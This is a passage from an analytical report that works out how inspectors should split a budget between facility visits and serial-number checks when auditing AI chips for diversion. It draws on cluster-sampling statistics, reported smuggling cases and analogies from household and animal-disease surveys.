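If 1 percent of chips are missing nationally and ρ is 0.2, a chip in the same facility as a missing chip has about a 21 percent chance of also being missing (own arithmetic), or about 21 times the national rate.

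### The design effect

The variance of an estimate measures how far it would typically stray from the truth if inspectors repeated the whole exercise with new random draws. For a single check the variance is p(1 − p), or σ² for short. If inspectors make m checks at one facility and add up the missing chips, the variance of the total has two parts. The m checks contribute σ² each. Every check also moves together with the m − 1 others, which adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The sum is

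mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Dividing by m² turns the total into the facility's average, and averaging over n facilities divides the variance by n again:

variance of the estimate = σ² / (n × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance of a simple random sample of n × m chips. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the price in precision of taking the checks in groups of m. (The formula assumes that facilities are equally large and that inspectors visit only a small fraction of them. In the running example they visit 10 to 19 percent, so their estimates would be slightly better than it implies.)

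Suppose ρ is 0.2 and inspectors follow the deep plan, with 100 checks at each of 100 facilities. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. Their 10,000 checks give about as much information as 481 checks (10,000 / 20.8) of chips drawn at random from the whole list. Statisticians call this smaller number the effective sample size.

Checking more chips at the same 100 facilities would hardly raise the effective sample size, which approaches n/ρ, here 500, as m grows. If inspectors checked all 1,000 chips at each facility, they would make 90,000 additional checks and gain the equivalent of about 17 independent ones (own arithmetic). They would have to visit more facilities to get past 500.

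### From a pattern of diversion to a value of ρ

The diverting share d and the missing share f are enough to calculate ρ. Suppose that a share d of facilities each lose a share f of their chips, and that the rest lose none. Overall, a share d × f of chips is missing. Two chips from one facility are both missing if the facility diverts, which has probability d, and if both chips are among those it lost, which has probability f². If chips in the same facility were no more alike than any others, the probability would be only (df)². The difference is

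df² − d²f² = df² × (1 − d)

A correlation is this difference divided by the variance of a single check, which is df × (1 − df). After canceling,

ρ = f(1 − d) / (1 − df)

When few facilities divert chips, d is small and ρ is close to f. An inspectorate can then estimate ρ as the fraction of chips missing from a facility that has lost some.

In each of the three patterns below, 10,000 of the million chips are missing. The last three columns give the effective sample size under each plan in the running example (our calculation).

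| Pattern | d | f | ρ | Deep plan | Middle plan | Wide plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered theft: ten chips gone from every facility | 100% | 1% | 0 | 10,000 | 3,320 | 950 |
| A fifth of the chips gone at 50 facilities | 5% | 20% | 0.19 | 500 | 715 | 537 |
| Ten emptied facilities | 1% | 100% | 1 | 100 | 166 | 190 |

Each plan does better in one row. The deep plan's advantage when theft is scattered is far larger than the wide plan's advantage when facilities are empty.

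Actual losses would be a mixture of facilities losing all their chips and losses spread across many facilities. When few chips are missing overall, ρ is close to the average share missing at the affected facilities, weighted by the number of chips each lost. If five facilities had lost all their chips and another 5,000 chips had disappeared evenly from the rest, ρ would be about 0.5 (own arithmetic).

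Bad record-keeping would lower ρ if it were equally bad at every facility. If 5 percent of facilities had sold a fifth of their chips, ρ would be 0.19. If every facility had also failed to record a year's replacements, at the 0.45 percent rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, ρ would fall to about 0.13 (own arithmetic). In practice, some operators probably keep much worse records than others, which would make the record-keeping errors cluster too.

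### Servers, racks and companies

Chips in the same server are also likely to be alike, because an operator who sells chips will often sell the whole server. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* mentions a planned installation of 250 servers with 2,000 H100s, or eight chips in each. If servers always leave whole, the eight chips in a server are either all present or all missing. An inspector who reads all eight serial numbers with one software command then learns no more than by reading one.

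But some smugglers take the chips and leave the servers. In some of the schemes US authorities uncovered in 2025, companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Against an operator who does that, each of the eight readings adds information.

The design effect can take racks into account. Suppose inspectors make m checks at a facility, k of them in each rack they open. Every chip in the sample then has k − 1 companions from its own rack and m − k from other racks, so

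design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ_r + (m − k)ρ_o

where ρ_r is the correlation between two chips in the same rack and ρ_o is the correlation between two chips in different racks of the same facility.

Suppose that 5 percent of facilities have each sold three complete racks out of 14. Then the correlation between chips in the same rack, ρ_r, is 1, and the correlation between chips in different racks of the same facility, ρ_o, is about 0.14. The design effect is about 11.4 if inspectors on the middle plan check ten chips in each of two racks, and about 4.9 if they draw the 20 chips at random from the whole facility. Their 3,320 checks give about as much information as 290 independent checks in the first case and 680 in the second.

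Spreading the checks means opening about 11 racks per visit instead of two. If each rack costs $100 to open, the $600,000 budget would cover 127 visits instead of 157, but the effective sample would still be larger, at about 520 instead of 270 (own arithmetic). Concentrating the checks would make more sense if racks were much more expensive to open, or if chips were removed one at a time.

Chips can also be clustered by company, since a company that diverts chips may do so at several of its data centers. Inspectors therefore learn less from visiting two data centers with the same owner than from visiting two unrelated ones. On the middle plan with ρ at 0.2, the effective sample is about 690. If each owner had two of the inspected facilities, and the correlation between chips at the two sites was 0.1, the effective sample would fall to about 490 (own arithmetic).

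### What known cases look like

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists cases in which someone diverted AI chips to China or allegedly did so, drawn from indictments and investigative reporting. The total is about 157,000 chips, and nearly all of them belong to a few large cases:

| Chips per case | Cases | Chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | 2 | About 130,000 | 82% |
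| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | About 28,000 | 18% |
| Under 1,000 | 3 | About 470 | 0.3% |

The grouping and arithmetic are this report's own, and because of rounding, the rows add up to slightly more than Epoch's total. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations. Each case in the table is a company or a smuggler, whose chips may have come from several data centers. The table therefore shows that the known losses cluster by company, but not how they cluster by facility.

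The largest case, from the same indictment that describes the replica servers, is the sale of $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to a single buyer. Epoch AI quotes prosecutors as alleging that the buyer could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went on to China through brokers. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the servers were diverted. If the buyer had declared all of them at one site, f would be at least 0.5 there, and ρ would be at least about 0.5. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports that Super Micro's co-founder, whom the Justice Department charged in the case, denies the charges.

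The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch cites, while NVIDIA had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips is about 37 percent of the imports (own arithmetic). Some or all of these chips might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's range for the number diverted is zero to 50,000.

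According to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, US agents and Singaporean law enforcement made an on-site end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The US agencies disclosed the check in November 2026 in an account of their investigation, but did not give a chip count or a result. The United States added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist a week later, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

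Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, it claims that reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by NVIDIA found no evidence of illicit transfers. The agencies announced no criminal charges against the company in their account, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

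The Taiwanese case is smaller, at 130 servers, but prosecutors have described it step by step. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports their account, which no court has yet tested. Flying Tiger allegedly pretended to have leased enough space for the servers at a data center run by Chief Telecom. Staff from NVIDIA and Super Micro visited the site before approving the sale, and two colleagues involved in the scheme hid that the space was missing. The group then sold 40 servers to one Chinese customer and 34 to another. Taiwanese authorities seized the last 56 before they could leave for Japan.

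At eight chips per server, the order came to 1,040 chips, about the size of one facility in the running example. Inspectors would have found 31 percent of the chips missing after the first customer's 40 servers had gone, 57 percent after both lots had gone, and 100 percent if the plan had succeeded (own arithmetic). These figures assume that the remaining servers would have been at the declared site, which the alleged lack of space makes doubtful. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, notes that the case involves false paperwork and no counterfeit hardware. If that is right, an inspector who went to Chief Telecom after the delivery and asked for a few of the serial numbers would probably have exposed the scheme.

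Smaller shipments are harder to interpret. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the average shipment would have held about nine chips, roughly as many as one server holds (own arithmetic).

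The value of ρ implied by nine missing chips depends on where they came from. If a small dealer declared nine chips and sold them all, f is 1. If someone took a single server from a facility with 1,000 chips, f is just under 1 percent. C4ADS traced shipments, not the data centers they came from, so its figures are consistent with both cases.

Whole racks are also moved. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips at a Shanghai data center, which a Chinese company had offered as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg's reporters identified the model by looking up its serial number in a public warranty database. They could not establish how the rack had reached China. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, they found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted it.

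### What the cases imply for ρ

In the Super Micro, Megaspeed and Taiwanese cases, the alleged or possible losses range from about a third of a buyer's chips to all of them. If losses at declared facilities are similar, ρ would be between 0.3 and 1. There are several reasons to expect it to be lower.

Investigators find large schemes more easily than small ones. A company that imports billions of dollars of hardware attracts attention, and, as Epoch points out, catching a repeat offender also reveals the offender's earlier deals. Suppose investigators find half of the chips lost to schemes on the scale of the two largest cases but only a twentieth of the rest. Epoch's 130,000 and 27,000 chips would then correspond to actual losses of 260,000 and 540,000. Investigators would have found about 20 percent of the total, close to Epoch's median guess of 25 percent. If large schemes take half the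 chips at a facility and small ones take 1 percent, ρ would be about 0.42 based on the known cases but only 0.17 based on the actual losses (own arithmetic).

Politics may also affect which cases become public. Unnamed sources told CBS News that the Commerce Department had cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving NVIDIA chips after meetings with the company's executives. A spokesman for the commerce secretary called the claim that the secretary had interfered "completely false". If the sources are right, the missing cases could involve large exporters as well as small ones, so it is unclear whether this would raise or lower ρ.

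Many of the chips may never have reached a facility that inspectors would visit. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the authorities in a Singaporean fraud case did not know whether servers shipped to Malaysia had stayed there. If a front company has to name a location for its chips and sends them elsewhere, that location is empty and f is 1. If it never has to name one, the chips are not on any inspector's list and have no effect on ρ. The known cases come from a trade without a full registry of locations, so they are a weak guide to how chips would go missing under such a registry.

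Front companies may also sell only some of their chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two likely routes for large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers and re-export all of them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk and re-export only a portion. If the shell companies had to declare a site, ρ there would be near 1. For the cloud companies, ρ would depend on the portion re-exported, which could be small enough to resemble ordinary losses.

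The definition of a facility also matters, because many data centers rent space to several customers. If Flying Tiger's 1,040 chips had been declared in a building that also held 9,000 chips belonging to honest tenants, losing all 1,040 would have made f only about 10 percent (own arithmetic). If inspectors treated each tenant's chips as a separate facility, f for Flying Tiger would again be 100 percent, and they could sample each tenant's chips during the same trip.

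A ρ of about 0.2 is therefore a reasonable middle assumption, but the known cases are compatible with values below 0.05 and with values close to 1. No published study appears to have measured ρ for chip diversion. Veterinarians use the same statistic in livestock disease surveys, because animals in a herd infect one another. If a tenth of herds had an infection and it had reached 30 percent of the animals in each infected herd, ρ would be about 0.28 (own arithmetic). A value from herds would not carry over to chips, because the missing share at a data center depends on how many chips someone decides to sell.

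An inspectorate would have to measure ρ through its own inspections, and a small pilot might not be enough. If one facility in 20 diverts chips, a pilot at 20 randomly chosen facilities has a 36 percent chance of including none of them (own arithmetic). Inspectors would then find no diversion and could not estimate how strongly it clusters. A complete count would help, even at a single company. CNA reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the firm published the results site by site, they would show whether any missing chips were spread evenly across Megaspeed's data centers or came mostly from one.

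## Which split best estimates how many chips are missing?

The best split for estimating the national loss is the one that gives the smallest variance for a given budget. A short formula gives the number of checks to make at each facility, based on the cost of a visit, the cost of a check and ρ (how alike the chips in one facility are). With the running example's prices and a ρ of 0.2, the formula gives 20 checks per facility, which is the middle plan.

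### The best number of checks

The derivation starts from the variance of the estimate,

variance = σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (n × m)

and from the number of visits that a budget will cover,

n = budget / (c_v + m × c_s)

Putting the second formula into the first and multiplying out the brackets gives

variance = (σ² / budget) × [c_v × ρ + c_s × (1 − ρ) + c_v × (1 − ρ) / m + c_s × ρ × m]

The first two terms in the square brackets don't contain m, so the split has no effect on them. The third term shrinks as m grows, because more checks share the cost of each visit. The fourth term grows with m, because inspectors spend more on chips that resemble the ones they have already checked. Multiplied together, the third and fourth terms always come to c_v × c_s × ρ × (1 − ρ), whatever m is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best m makes these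 two terms equal:

m = √[(c_v / c_s) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Inspectors then find n by dividing the budget by the cost of one visit with m checks.

The best m doesn't depend on the budget. Doubling the budget halves the variance of every split, so their ranking stays the same. With $1.2 million instead of $600,000, inspectors should visit 333 facilities instead of 166 and still make 20 checks at each (own arithmetic). The same m also minimizes a government's cost of meeting a required margin of error.

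Statisticians have known this result for more than 70 years. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter's *clusOpt2*, the manual page for a software function that calculates sample sizes, cites a 1953 textbook by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow, *Sample Survey Methods and Theory*. The other standard reference is Cochran's *Sampling Techniques*, also from 1953. Among more recent course notes, *Cluster Sampling* derives the result with calculus, and *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* includes a numerical search that finds the same split as the formula.

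The table gives the best split in the running example for several values of ρ. The last two columns use the cost ratios for a slow check that rules out a replica (20) and for a quick label scan (400).

| ρ | Best m | Facilities visited | Total checks | Best m, cost ratio 20 | Best m, cost ratio 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 9,900 | 44 | 199 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 138 | 6,072 | 19 | 87 |
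| 0.2 | 20 | 166 | 3,320 | 9 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 181 | 1,810 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 194 | 582 | 1 | 7 |

By this report's own arithmetic, the deep plan, with 100 checks at each facility, is almost exactly right if ρ is 0.01, and the wide plan, with five, is right if ρ is 0.8. When diversion is rare, ρ is roughly the share of chips missing at an affected facility. The deep plan therefore suits cases where affected facilities have lost about 1 percent of their chips, and the wide plan suits cases where they have lost about 80 percent.

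Because m grows with the square root of the cost ratio, it only doubles if visits become four times as expensive. At a ρ of 0.2, the cost ratios of 70 to 330 estimated earlier give between 17 and 36 checks per facility. If ρ is 0.3 or more, as the largest known diversion cases suggest, the prices in the running example give no more than about 15 (own arithmetic).

The formula gives unusable values of m at the extremes. If every diverting facility has sold all its chips, ρ is 1 and m is zero. The course notes on optimum sample sizes recommend raising any result below one to one, which in the running example means one check at each of 198 facilities. If losses are equally likely everywhere, ρ is 0 and m is infinite. Inspectors should then check every chip at each facility they visit, and the budget would cover 18 facilities.

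### How much a poor split costs

Inspectors don't have to find the best m exactly. If ρ is 0.2 and 10,000 of the million chips are missing, the running example gives these results:

| Checks per facility | Facilities visited | Variance above the minimum | Typical error in the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 31% | 4,300 chips |
| 10 | 181 | 7% | 3,900 chips |
| 20 | 166 | 0% | 3,800 chips |
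| 40 | 142 | 7% | 3,900 chips |
| 80 | 111 | 31% | 4,300 chips |
| 100 | 100 | 44% | 4,500 chips |

Making half or twice as many checks at each facility as the formula recommends raises the typical error (the standard error, or square root of the variance) by the same amount, only about 3 percent. Even the deep plan, which makes five times the recommended number of checks at each facility, raises it by only a fifth. These figures are this report's own calculations.

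The curve is this flat because most of the variance doesn't depend on the split. With ρ at 0.2, the four terms in the square brackets are 600, 24, 2,400/m and 6m. At the best split, m = 20, they add up to 864, and the first two make up 72 percent of that. Doubling m to 40 cuts the third term from 120 to 60 and raises the fourth from 120 to 240, so the total rises by only 60.

A poor split increases the variance more when ρ is lower, especially if inspectors make too few checks at each facility. With ρ at 0.01, the wide plan has about 5.5 times the variance of the best split, because inspectors spend 95 percent of their money on travel and entry when almost any facility would have given the same result.

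This flatness lets inspectors plan in whole working days. At 40 checks a day, as in the earlier example, they can make 40 checks at each of 142 facilities or 80 at each of 111. With ρ at 0.2, the first plan is clearly better, and its variance is only about 7 percent above the minimum in the table. A second day at the same facility is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 0.03 (own arithmetic), meaning that diverting facilities typically lose less than 3 percent of their chips.

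### Racks as a third stage

If opening a rack is expensive, inspectors also have to decide how many racks to open at each facility. They then sample in three stages: facilities, racks inside them and chips inside the racks. Suppose they open k racks at each facility and check q chips in each rack, which makes m equal to k × q. The variance and the cost become

variance = σ² × [A / n + B / (n × k) + C / (n × k × q)]

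cost = n × (c_v + k × c_r + k × q × c_s)

Here A is the share of a single check's variance that comes from differences between facilities, B is the share from differences between racks in the same facility, and C is the share from differences between chips in the same rack. The three shares add up to 1. A equals ρ_o, the correlation between chips in different racks of one facility, and A + B equals ρ_r, the correlation between chips in the same rack, both introduced earlier for racks.

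The best choices are

k = √[(B × c_v) / (A × c_r)]

q = √[(C × c_r) / (B × c_s)]

Each formula compares two neighboring stages. Inspectors should open more racks in each facility if the racks there differ a lot, or if visits are expensive compared with opening a rack. They should check more chips in each rack if those chips differ a lot, or if opening a rack is expensive compared with checking a chip. *PracTools* (2015), an article by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter about their software, gives equivalent formulas. Their *clusOpt3* manual page also refers readers to Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow for the formulas.

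Suppose A is 0.2, B is 0.2 and C is 0.6, and opening a rack costs $120. The formulas give five racks per facility and about 3.5 chips per rack. Checking three chips per rack would allow 148 visits and checking four would allow 142, with practically the same variance. Each facility would get 15 or 20 checks, close to the earlier answer of 20, so including racks mainly affects how inspectors should spread their checks.

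Spreading the sampled chips across racks matters most when the alternative is to take them all from one rack. For the same money, the estimate's variance would be 41 percent higher with 20 chips from one rack than with four chips from each of five racks. Compared with that five-rack split, it would be 12 percent higher with ten chips from each of two racks and 6 percent higher with two chips from each of ten racks (own arithmetic).

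In the earlier example where 5 percent of facilities had each sold three complete racks out of 14, C is zero. At these prices, inspectors should then open about 11 of the 14 racks and check one chip in each (own arithmetic).

The formulas rarely give whole numbers, so inspectors should recalculate a plan's cost after rounding. In an example from Valliant and colleagues with a budget of 100,000, the best plan has 28.3 units at the first stage, 7.1 at the second and 2.7 at the third. They round these to 28, 7 and 3, which brings the cost to 104,160, or 4 percent over budget (own arithmetic).

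### Experience from household surveys

Nobody appears to have used these formulas to plan chip inspections, but survey organisations have faced the same choice for decades. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) collect information about contraception, births and child health in developing countries. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) compares the number of women interviewed in each neighborhood with the number the formula recommends. It is a working paper without peer review, and Aliaga and Ren both worked for ORC Macro, the company that ran the surveys.

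In a typical survey, staff draw census areas at random, with more populated areas more likely to be chosen. They then visit each chosen area to list and map all its households, draw a fixed number of households from the list, and interview every woman aged 15 to 49 in those households. The listing and the travel between areas correspond to the visit cost of a chip inspection, and each interview corresponds to a serial check.

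Aliaga and Ren took cost ratios from past surveys in eight countries. They calculated ρ from the design effects of those surveys, using the share of married women who used contraception. They then worked out how much larger the standard error was than it would have been with the best number of interviews per area:

| Country | Cost ratio | ρ | Best number of women per area | Actual number | Increase in standard error |
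|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 10 | 0.025 | 20 | 33 | 3% |
| Uganda | 10 | 0.037 | 16 | 25 | 2% |
| Jordan | 12 | 0.067 | 13 | 12 | 0% |
| Ethiopia | 12 | 0.052 | 15 | 34 | 9% |
| Haiti | 15 | 0.084 | 13 | 33 | 11% |
| Turkey | 27 | 0.031 | 29 | 20 | 2% |
| Burkina Faso | 48 | 0.058 | 28 | 32 | 0% |
| Togo | 52 | 0.023 | 47 | 31 | 2% |

In Ethiopia and Haiti, staff interviewed more than twice the formula's optimum number of women per area, but the standard error was only about a tenth larger than necessary. The variance was about 18 percent larger in Ethiopia and 24 percent larger in Haiti (own arithmetic). ρ averaged 0.06 across 48 surveys and a wide range of questions. Aliaga and Ren conclude that about 20 women per area is best when ρ and the cost ratio are moderate. Survey staff had already settled on 20 to 30 through experience.

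The study is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because Aliaga and Ren calculated the losses from the formula itself instead of running surveys with different splits and comparing their precision. They do show that the costs and correlations of real surveys lead to a workable plan, and that experienced staff had arrived at a similar one.

The running example also gives 20, partly by coincidence. Its cost ratio of 100 is much higher than in the surveys, which favors more checks at each facility, but its ρ of 0.2 is also higher, which favors fewer. The two effects roughly cancel out.

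Survey planners also vary the number of interviews by location. Travel usually costs less in towns than in the countryside, so staff often interview fewer women in each urban area than in each rural one, and otherwise the same number. Chip inspectors could do the same. If ρ is 0.2, they should make about 12 checks at a nearby facility that costs $1,000 to visit and about 37 at a distant one that costs $10,000. The share of distant facilities they visit should be about a third of the share they visit nearby (own arithmetic).

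A survey uses one sample to answer many questions, and the best number of interviews per area differs by question. Whether medical staff attended a birth depends heavily on where a woman lives, with an average ρ of 0.22, so at a cost ratio of 20 the best number is about eight women per area. Whether a woman wants to delay her next child hardly depends on where she lives, with a ρ of about 0.01, so the best number is 44. Chip inspectors would face the same conflict if they measured both diversion, which probably clusters, and unrecorded replacements, which may be spread more evenly.

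### When the assumptions don't hold

The formula for m assumes that costs rise linearly, that all facilities are the same size, and that inspectors visit only a few of many facilities.

If inspectors can visit several facilities on one trip, travel costs rise more slowly than the number of visits. For this situation, Aliaga and Ren present a cost function from Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow:

budget = c_0 × √n + n × (c_v + m × c_s)

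The first term is the cost of travel between sites, which grows with the square root of the number of visits. The coefficient c_0 is larger for larger countries. Aliaga and Ren put it at 78 for Haiti and 515 for Ethiopia, with the same cost per mile in both. In this version, c_v covers only the other costs of a visit.

With this cost function, the best m depends on how much one more visit would add to the travel bill. That amount falls as the number of visits rises, so the budget does affect the split. Suppose again that $2,000 of the $3,000 visit cost is for travel, and that the total travel bill for 166 visits is the same as before. With ρ at 0.2, the best plan would be about 16 checks at each of 175 facilities, or about 15 at each of 450 if the budget doubled (own arithmetic). This change in m is small, and it matters even less in practice because the curve is flat.

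Differences in size matter more, since data centers range from a few racks to tens of thousands of chips. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2020) compares three designs for groups of different sizes, including cases where a group's size is related to the quantity being measured. It recommends making each group's chance of selection proportional to its size, then sampling the same number of individuals from each selected group. Inspectors would then be ten times as likely to visit a facility with 10,000 chips as one with 1,000, but would check the same number of chips at either.

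A very large facility could be drawn several times. If one site held a tenth of all the chips, it would come up about 17 times in 166 draws. Inspectors could do all 17 sets of 20 checks, or about 340 in total (own arithmetic), in a single trip. They could then use the 16 visits saved to inspect other facilities.

Assuming that inspectors visit few facilities out of many affects the margin of error but not the best m. Aliaga and Ren start from a more exact variance formula, which subtracts the between-facility variance divided by N, the number of facilities that exist. This amount is the same for every split, so the best split stays the same until the budget is large enough to visit every facility.

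The subtraction does reduce the cost of a precise estimate. Suppose that 10,000 chips are missing, ρ is 0.2, and a government wants a typical error of 2,500 chips. Under the simple formula, it would need 20 checks at each of 380 facilities, which would cost $1.37 million. Because 380 is more than a third of all the facilities, the subtraction makes a large difference, reducing the number of facilities to about 290 and the cost to $1.04 million (own arithmetic).

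## Which split is most likely to catch diversion at all?

Inspectors who only want to know whether anyone is diverting chips need to confirm one missing chip. At the running example's prices, they should make about 15 checks per facility if each diverting facility has lost a fifth of its chips. To estimate the national loss in the same situation, they would make about 20.

### The probability of catching one

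To catch a diversion, inspectors must visit a facility where it has happened and then check at least one of the missing chips. If a facility has lost a share f of its chips, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is still there. All m checks do so with probability (1 − f)^m, so the visit exposes the diversion with probability

h = 1 − (1 − f)^m

A randomly chosen facility is a diverting one with probability d, so a visit exposes a diversion with probability d × h. The program fails only if all n visits fail, which means that it succeeds with probability

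P = 1 − (1 − d × [1 − (1 − f)^m])^n

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 facilities have each sold 200 of their 1,000 chips. Then d is 2 percent, f is 20 percent, and 4,000 chips are missing in total. For $600,000, inspectors could choose any of these plans (own arithmetic):

| Checks per facility | Facilities visited | Chance of exposing a diverting facility on a visit | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
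| 2 | 196 | 36% | 76% |
| 5 (wide plan) | 190 | 67% | 92% |
| 15 | 173 | 96% | 97% |
| 20 (middle plan) | 166 | 99% | 96% |
| 40 | 142 | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| 100 (deep plan) | 100 | Practically 100% | 87% |

If inspectors instead drew chips one at a time from the whole list, the same money would cover about 220 checks and give them a 59 percent chance. (The formula treats every draw as independent. Real inspectors would not visit a facility or check a chip twice, which raises these figures by one or two percentage points at most.)

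The number of visits limits the chance of catching diversion, however thorough the checks are. On the deep plan, inspectors are almost certain to expose any diverting facility they visit, but there is a 13 percent chance that they visit none. By the same formula, a 95 percent chance of catching diversion requires at least 149 visits. If only one facility in the country has diverted chips, every plan within the $600,000 budget has less than a 20 percent chance of catching it, because the budget covers at most 198 visits (own arithmetic).

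### The best number of checks

When d is small, the probability that every visit fails is close to e^(−n × d × h). Inspectors should therefore make n × h as large as possible. Since n is the budget divided by the cost of one visit with its checks, the best m maximizes the chance of exposure per dollar:

[1 − (1 − f)^m] / (c_v + m × c_s)

To find it, let λ = −ln(1 − f), so that (1 − f)^m becomes e^(−λm). Setting the derivative to zero gives

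λ × e^(−λm) × (c_v + m × c_s) = c_s × (1 − e^(−λm))

Dividing both sides by c_s, multiplying by e^(λm) and writing x for λm leaves

e^x = 1 + x + λ × c_v / c_s

Inspectors can solve this equation for x by trial and error, then divide x by λ to get m. If f is 20 percent, λ is 0.223, and at a cost ratio of 100 the last term is 22.3. Both sides are about 26.6 when x is 3.28, so m is 3.28 / 0.223, or about 15.

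Neither the budget nor d appears in the equation. The approximation also stays close when diversion is common. If half of all facilities were diverting chips, the best m would rise only from 15 to 16 (own arithmetic).

The table compares the best m for catching a diversion with the best m for estimating the loss when the cost ratio is 100 and 2 percent of facilities divert (own arithmetic).

| Missing share f | Best m for catching | Chance of exposure on a visit | Best m for estimating |
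|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 114 | 68% | 101 |
| 2% | 75 | 78% | 71 |
| 5% | 41 | 88% | 44 |
| 20% | 15 | 96% | 20 |
| 50% | 6 | 98% | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The best m is small for large losses because the first few checks provide most of the chance of detection. At a facility that has lost a fifth of its chips, the first five checks have a 67 percent chance of exposing the loss, and the next five raise it to 89 percent. The fifteenth check adds 0.88 percentage points and the sixteenth adds 0.70, each for $30. Spending that $30 on visits to new facilities, with 15 checks at each, would add about 0.84 points. This is slightly less than the fifteenth check adds but more than the sixteenth does, so the best m here is 15 (own arithmetic).

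### When the two aims call for different splits

When losses are large, catching diversion takes fewer checks per facility than estimating its extent, because finding a second missing chip at the same facility only helps with the estimate. When a facility has lost less than about 3 percent of its chips, catching diversion takes slightly more checks than estimating it, because most short visits would find no missing chips.

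At the running example's prices, the difference is too small to matter. Making 20 checks per facility instead of 15 would lower the chance of catching diversion from 96.6 to 96.4 percent. The gap widens when visits are more expensive. At a cost ratio of 400, the best m is 20 for catching and 40 for estimating if f is 20 percent, and 8 and 20 if f is 50 percent (own arithmetic).

It matters much more which losses the inspectors want to be able to catch. This table gives the chance of catching at least one diversion for $600,000 when 2 percent of facilities are diverting (own arithmetic):

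| Checks per facility | f = 2% | f = 20% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 92% | 98% |
| 15 | 60% | 97% | 97% |
| 40 | 79% | 94% | 94% |
| 75 | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 83% | 87% | 87% |

Overestimating how many chips each facility has lost hurts inspectors' chance of catching diversion more than underestimating it. Inspectors who make five checks per facility are very likely to catch diversion that empties whole facilities, but they would probably miss it if 20 facilities had each lost 2 percent of their chips. Making 40 checks per facility lowers their chance of catching the first kind of diversion by only about four percentage points and more than doubles their chance of catching the second.

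Small losses are easier to catch if each check covers several chips. Seed inspectors looking for genetically modified maize do something similar when they mix material from several plants and test it all at once. *Optimal sample sizes for group testing in two-stage sampling* (Montesinos-López, Eskridge and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many such mixtures to test per field when the aim is to estimate the share of modified plants. The nearest equivalent for chips is the software command that lists every serial number in a server. Suppose this check covers eight chips and costs $30, and the operator has taken 2 percent of the chips, one at a time from different servers. The best plan would then be to check about 19 servers at each of 168 facilities, and the chance of catching the diversion would be 96 percent instead of 83 percent (own arithmetic). There would be no such gain if the operator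 had taken whole servers.

### Surveys for animal disease

Veterinarians have worked on the same problem for decades. Before buying livestock, a trading partner may ask a country to show that it is free of a disease. Veterinarians then choose herds at random and test some animals in each, aiming for a high probability of finding at least one infected animal if the disease is present. Because infection spreads within herds, they plan with two figures, the share of herds that are infected and the share of animals infected in an infected herd, which correspond to d and f. The lowest level of infection that the survey must be able to detect is called the design prevalence.

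Ian Kopacka of the Austrian Agency for Health and Food Safety wrote software that finds the cheapest survey plan. *FFD* demonstrates it on simulated data that resemble Austria's 15,287 sheep herds. The survey must have a 95 percent chance of finding a disease if 0.2 percent of herds are infected and a fifth of the sheep in those herds have it. The test detects 90 percent of infected sheep. Each herd costs 30 to visit and each test costs 7, in an unspecified currency.

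| Plan | Herds visited | Sheep tested | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sheep per herd | 1,830 | 7,854 | 109,881 |
| Enough sheep for a 90% chance of exposing each infected herd | 1,564 | 10,743 | 122,124 |
| Enough sheep for a 70% chance of exposing each infected herd | 2,011 | 9,845 | 129,248 |

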